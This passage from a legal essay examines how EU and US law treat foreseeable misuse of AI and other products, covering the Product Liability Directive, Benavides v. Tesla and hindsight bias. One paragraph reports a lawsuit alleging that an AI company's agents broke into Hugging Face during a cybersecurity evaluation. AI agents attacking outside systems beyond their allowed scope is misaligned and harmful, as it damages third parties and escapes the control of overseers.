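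Staffing is also limited at EU level. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates the most capable models has 36 people. That unit doesn't review exam tools, but the AI Office now has to supervise many high-risk systems as well as models. The amendment provides for the Office to receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

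There seems to be no reliable count of the notified bodies that are ready to work under the AI Act. Bodies that already assess regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act, and the duties for those products start on 2 August 2028. If many bodies apply just before the deadline, national authorities will have about six months to process the applications. A manufacturer of medical AI would do well to ask its notified body now whether it intends to apply.

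## How do courts decide whether a misuse was foreseeable?

A court decides who pays for harm that one event has already caused, whereas a regulator can examine a misuse analysis before anyone is hurt and reviews the whole file because it wants the system fixed.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that looks for fractures in adults' X-rays. A doctor runs a child's X-ray through it, the tool misses a fracture, and the bone heals badly. A regulator would ask whether the manufacturer had searched properly for every kind of misuse, but a court only needs to consider this misuse and this injury. The manufacturer can still lose despite excellent documentation if the tool wasn't safe enough. If nothing goes wrong, a manufacturer may never face a claim, even if its documentation is careless.

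### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance points out that Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider several circumstances, including how people could be expected to use the product. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", but the final article mentions only use.

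Recital 31 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes most of this apparent advantage for manufacturers. It includes in foreseeable use any misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. This is probably narrower than the AI Act's definition, which also covers deliberate abuse. The directive would probably cover a doctor in a busy emergency department who uses the tool on a child when no children's version is available, but it might not cover one who enters a false age to get past a check.

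Under the recital, a warning also can't by itself make a defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't rely on the common defence that it printed a warning such as "adults only" on the box.

The directive doesn't help most people harmed by the exam and hiring tools in earlier examples. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone doesn't create liability under it. A pupil who loses a university place therefore has to rely on national law, such as negligence or discrimination law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

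Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
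- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use

If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 9 of the AI Act is probably a mandatory safety rule of this kind. It won't apply to medical AI until August 2028, so until then the child's lawyer would have to argue from medical device law.

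A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody, not just its own staff, could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defense might cover a bizarre internal failure in a model, but it is very unlikely to cover a doctor who uses a tool designed for adults on a child. The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the child, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

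Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). In early December it is unclear how many of the 27 will meet the deadline. Any delay matters to claimants, because a patient generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until the state has transposed it. Meanwhile, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

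### The misuse file as evidence

The child's lawyer will ask for the risk management file, and its effect depends on what the manufacturer wrote in it:

| What the file shows about use on children | Likely effect in court |
| --- | --- |
| Foreseen, and the tool rejects images of patients under 18 | Helps, especially if tests show that the check works |
| Foreseen, with only a line in the manual | Hurts, because the manufacturer knew and did little |
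| Not mentioned | Hurts if similar products had the same problem, and may show a breach of safety rules |
| The manufacturer won't produce the file | The court presumes a defect |

A provider that documents a risk but controls it weakly can therefore look worse than one that never identified the risk. A 2000 study by the economist Kip Viscusi offers some experimental support for this concern. Nearly 500 Americans eligible for jury service judged carmakers in hypothetical cases, and they tended to punish a company for having weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. They treated companies that had put a *higher* value on a life more harshly, although a higher value should have led those companies to spend more on safety.

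Those were punitive damages, which the directive doesn't provide for. In a claim under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for a defect whether or not it knew of the danger, so it risks less by making a candid entry than it would in an American court, and more if the file is missing. European companies therefore have less reason than American ones to discourage their engineers from recording dangers.

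### Foreseeable misuse in American law

American courts have long expected manufacturers to allow for some misuse, and the dispute is often over how precisely they had to foresee it. In *Moran v. Fabergé*, a Maryland case from 1975, a teenager poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned a friend. Maryland's highest court held that it was enough that Fabergé could foresee its cologne coming near a flame in somebody's home, even if nobody there had imagined this particular use.

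Most disputes about foreseeability depend partly on how specifically the misuse is described. It is easy to foresee that a doctor will use an X-ray tool on a patient outside its tested range. But the same accident could be described as a doctor using the tool on a nine-year-old with a rare bone disease during a power cut, which is not easy to foresee. Manufacturers will naturally prefer the more detailed description because it makes the misuse seem less foreseeable.

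Florida, where the most important case about a driver assistance system arose, has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably unsafe without that design. Neither test makes a manufacturer liable for every foreseeable accident or requires it to sell the safest product possible.

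### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour on a road where Autopilot's limit was 45. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

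McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking, that he knew the car wasn't self-driving, and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom considered whether the claims were strong enough to put before a jury. She dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims but let the design and warning claims go ahead.

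Much of the evidence that the misuse was foreseeable came from Tesla itself:

- In the three months that McGee owned the car, Autopilot had shut him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot.
- In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.
- The manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on this two-lane county road.

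In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board had also recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't reply. The plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors was already restricting its system by location.

Tesla answered that it had no duty to warn drivers of the danger of not watching the road, because every driver knows it. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

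Bloom's treatment of the warnings should worry anyone who writes instructions for use. On the car's screen, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not what could happen if they didn't, so she regarded the messages as instructions rather than warnings. The manual did mention serious injury and death, but McGee had never read it, which in Florida would normally end the claim. However, Tesla supplied the manual only on the car's touchscreen, where an expert said it was hard to reach, and Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read it.

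Tesla's best argument was about causation. Drivers used their phones long before Autopilot, and other people have run the same stop sign without it. Missy Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs, conceded that she couldn't know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car. Bloom answered that an accident can have several legal causes, and that the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial one.

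In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, and Tesla's share came to

33% × $129 million ≈ $43 million

of which Carrier Management (2026) gives $19.5 million as the award to Benavides's estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Juries don't give reasons, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* takes the verdict as a sign that this one accepted both main criticisms of the design: that Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't meant for, and that it monitored drivers badly.

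Under the EU directive, McGee's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims, because he was a third party. On the same valuation, Tesla would have had to pay the full $129 million, but no punitive damages under the directive. A European court would be very unlikely to reach that valuation.

The verdict may still be overturned. Bloom upheld it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December. The Chamber objects to a duty to adopt features that weren't standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to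 Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is counted, the reduced punitive award would be about $128 million.

In February 2025, however, a Florida state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because the evidence indicated that the system was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom distinguished that case partly because its record apparently had no evidence of what Tesla knew or could have fixed. It also seems to matter that the people hurt in Bloom's case, Benavides and Angulo, had not misused anything. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla at all.

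### A claim with no customer in it

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

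The harmful conduct was the agents' own, during the company's own test. No customer used them wrongly, so this is not a misuse case in the sense of the AI Act. The court may still face the problem in *Moran*, because agents getting round restrictions is much easier to foresee than hundreds of them attacking a particular company. The claim is pending, so it is not yet a precedent.

### Why harm looks predictable afterwards

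Jurors who have heard how somebody died can't easily imagine not knowing it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in 1975. In one experiment, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened, and didn't tell a fifth group how the war ended. He then asked all the students how likely each outcome had been beforehand.

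Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they couldn't ignore it.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski ran an experiment that resembled a trial. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a drawbridge guard in winter to prevent a flood. The guard was necessary only if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the participants who had to decide in advance, 24% wanted the guard, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not having one. A warning from the judge about hindsight made no noticeable difference.

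Knowing how a case turned out can affect how likely judges think that outcome was. In a 2001 study by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, 167 American federal magistrate judges read about an appeal and chose the result they thought had been most likely. About 82% of those told that the appeals court had upheld the decision chose that outcome, but only 28% of those told that the court had thrown the decision out thought it had been most likely to uphold it. However, a 2011 study of about 900 judges by the same researchers found that judges ruled similarly on whether the police had good grounds for a search, regardless of whether they knew what the search had found. Detailed legal rules may have helped in those rulings, and the "reasonably foreseeable" standard gives judges far less guidance.

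None of these experiments involved AI or a real company's records, and dated records should reduce the effect of hindsight. For example, McGee's 23 shutdowns were already in Tesla's data before the crash. But hindsight can still affect which records seem important. The exam company's file has 60 entries, and after an accident people will probably focus on the one that came true.

### Should courts review the decision instead?

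Company law has a remedy for hindsight. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't hold directors liable for a decision that turned out badly if they made it in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest. A 2026 proposal, which also favours the cost-benefit reading of Article 9, would carry this idea over to AI risk management. Courts and regulators would ask:

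1. Did the provider act in good faith? It would have to explain why it chose its measures of risk.
2. Did it decide on enough information? The court would look at who was responsible, how information reached them and what they documented.

If both answers were yes, the court would not substitute its own view of whether the misuse was foreseeable or whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The argument for this approach is that judges can check both answers without technical expertise, and that providers who expect to lose in court after any accident will keep useful systems off the market. Some failures of AI systems really are unforeseeable, and a court may find that hard to believe when the harm is terrible.

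One objection to reviewing a provider's process is that it rewards paperwork, and company law provides some evidence for this. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with hardly any documents. The case shows that a review of process can have serious consequences. But boards responded by routinely buying "fairness opinions" from investment banks, and critics have long doubted that these make the decisions much better. An AI provider could likewise buy a risk report mainly for legal protection.

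The objection about rights is more serious. Shareholders choose to invest, can sell, and share in the profit when a risk pays off. A job applicant whom the hiring tool marks down did not choose the tool and gets nothing from the risk. The proposal concedes that the rule was made neither for harm to outsiders nor for legal duties, but replies that the problem of hindsight is the same. It is the same, but that doesn't explain why the applicant should bear the burden of solving it. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk actually be judged acceptable, and if a provider's good faith is enough to satisfy that requirement, a sincere company with low standards will meet it.

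*Benavides* is a useful test of the proposal. Tesla had plenty of information, so the case would have depended on whether it acted in good faith, and perhaps on whether somebody had written a sensible memo explaining why Autopilot should stay available on county roads. It seems wrong for the victims' rights to depend on that memo. In Europe, they wouldn't in a claim under the Product Liability Directive, because liability there depends on whether the product was defective, not on how carefully the company made its decision. The proposal could matter only when an authority enforces Article 9, or when a claimant has to prove fault or a breach of that article.

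Even there, it would be better to limit deference to the provider's search for misuses. A court that knows what went wrong will struggle to judge when the provider should have stopped looking, but it can check the search as an inspector would. Once the provider has listed a misuse, it has already foreseen it, so the risk of hindsight is a much weaker reason to defer. The court should then decide for itself whether the control was good enough.
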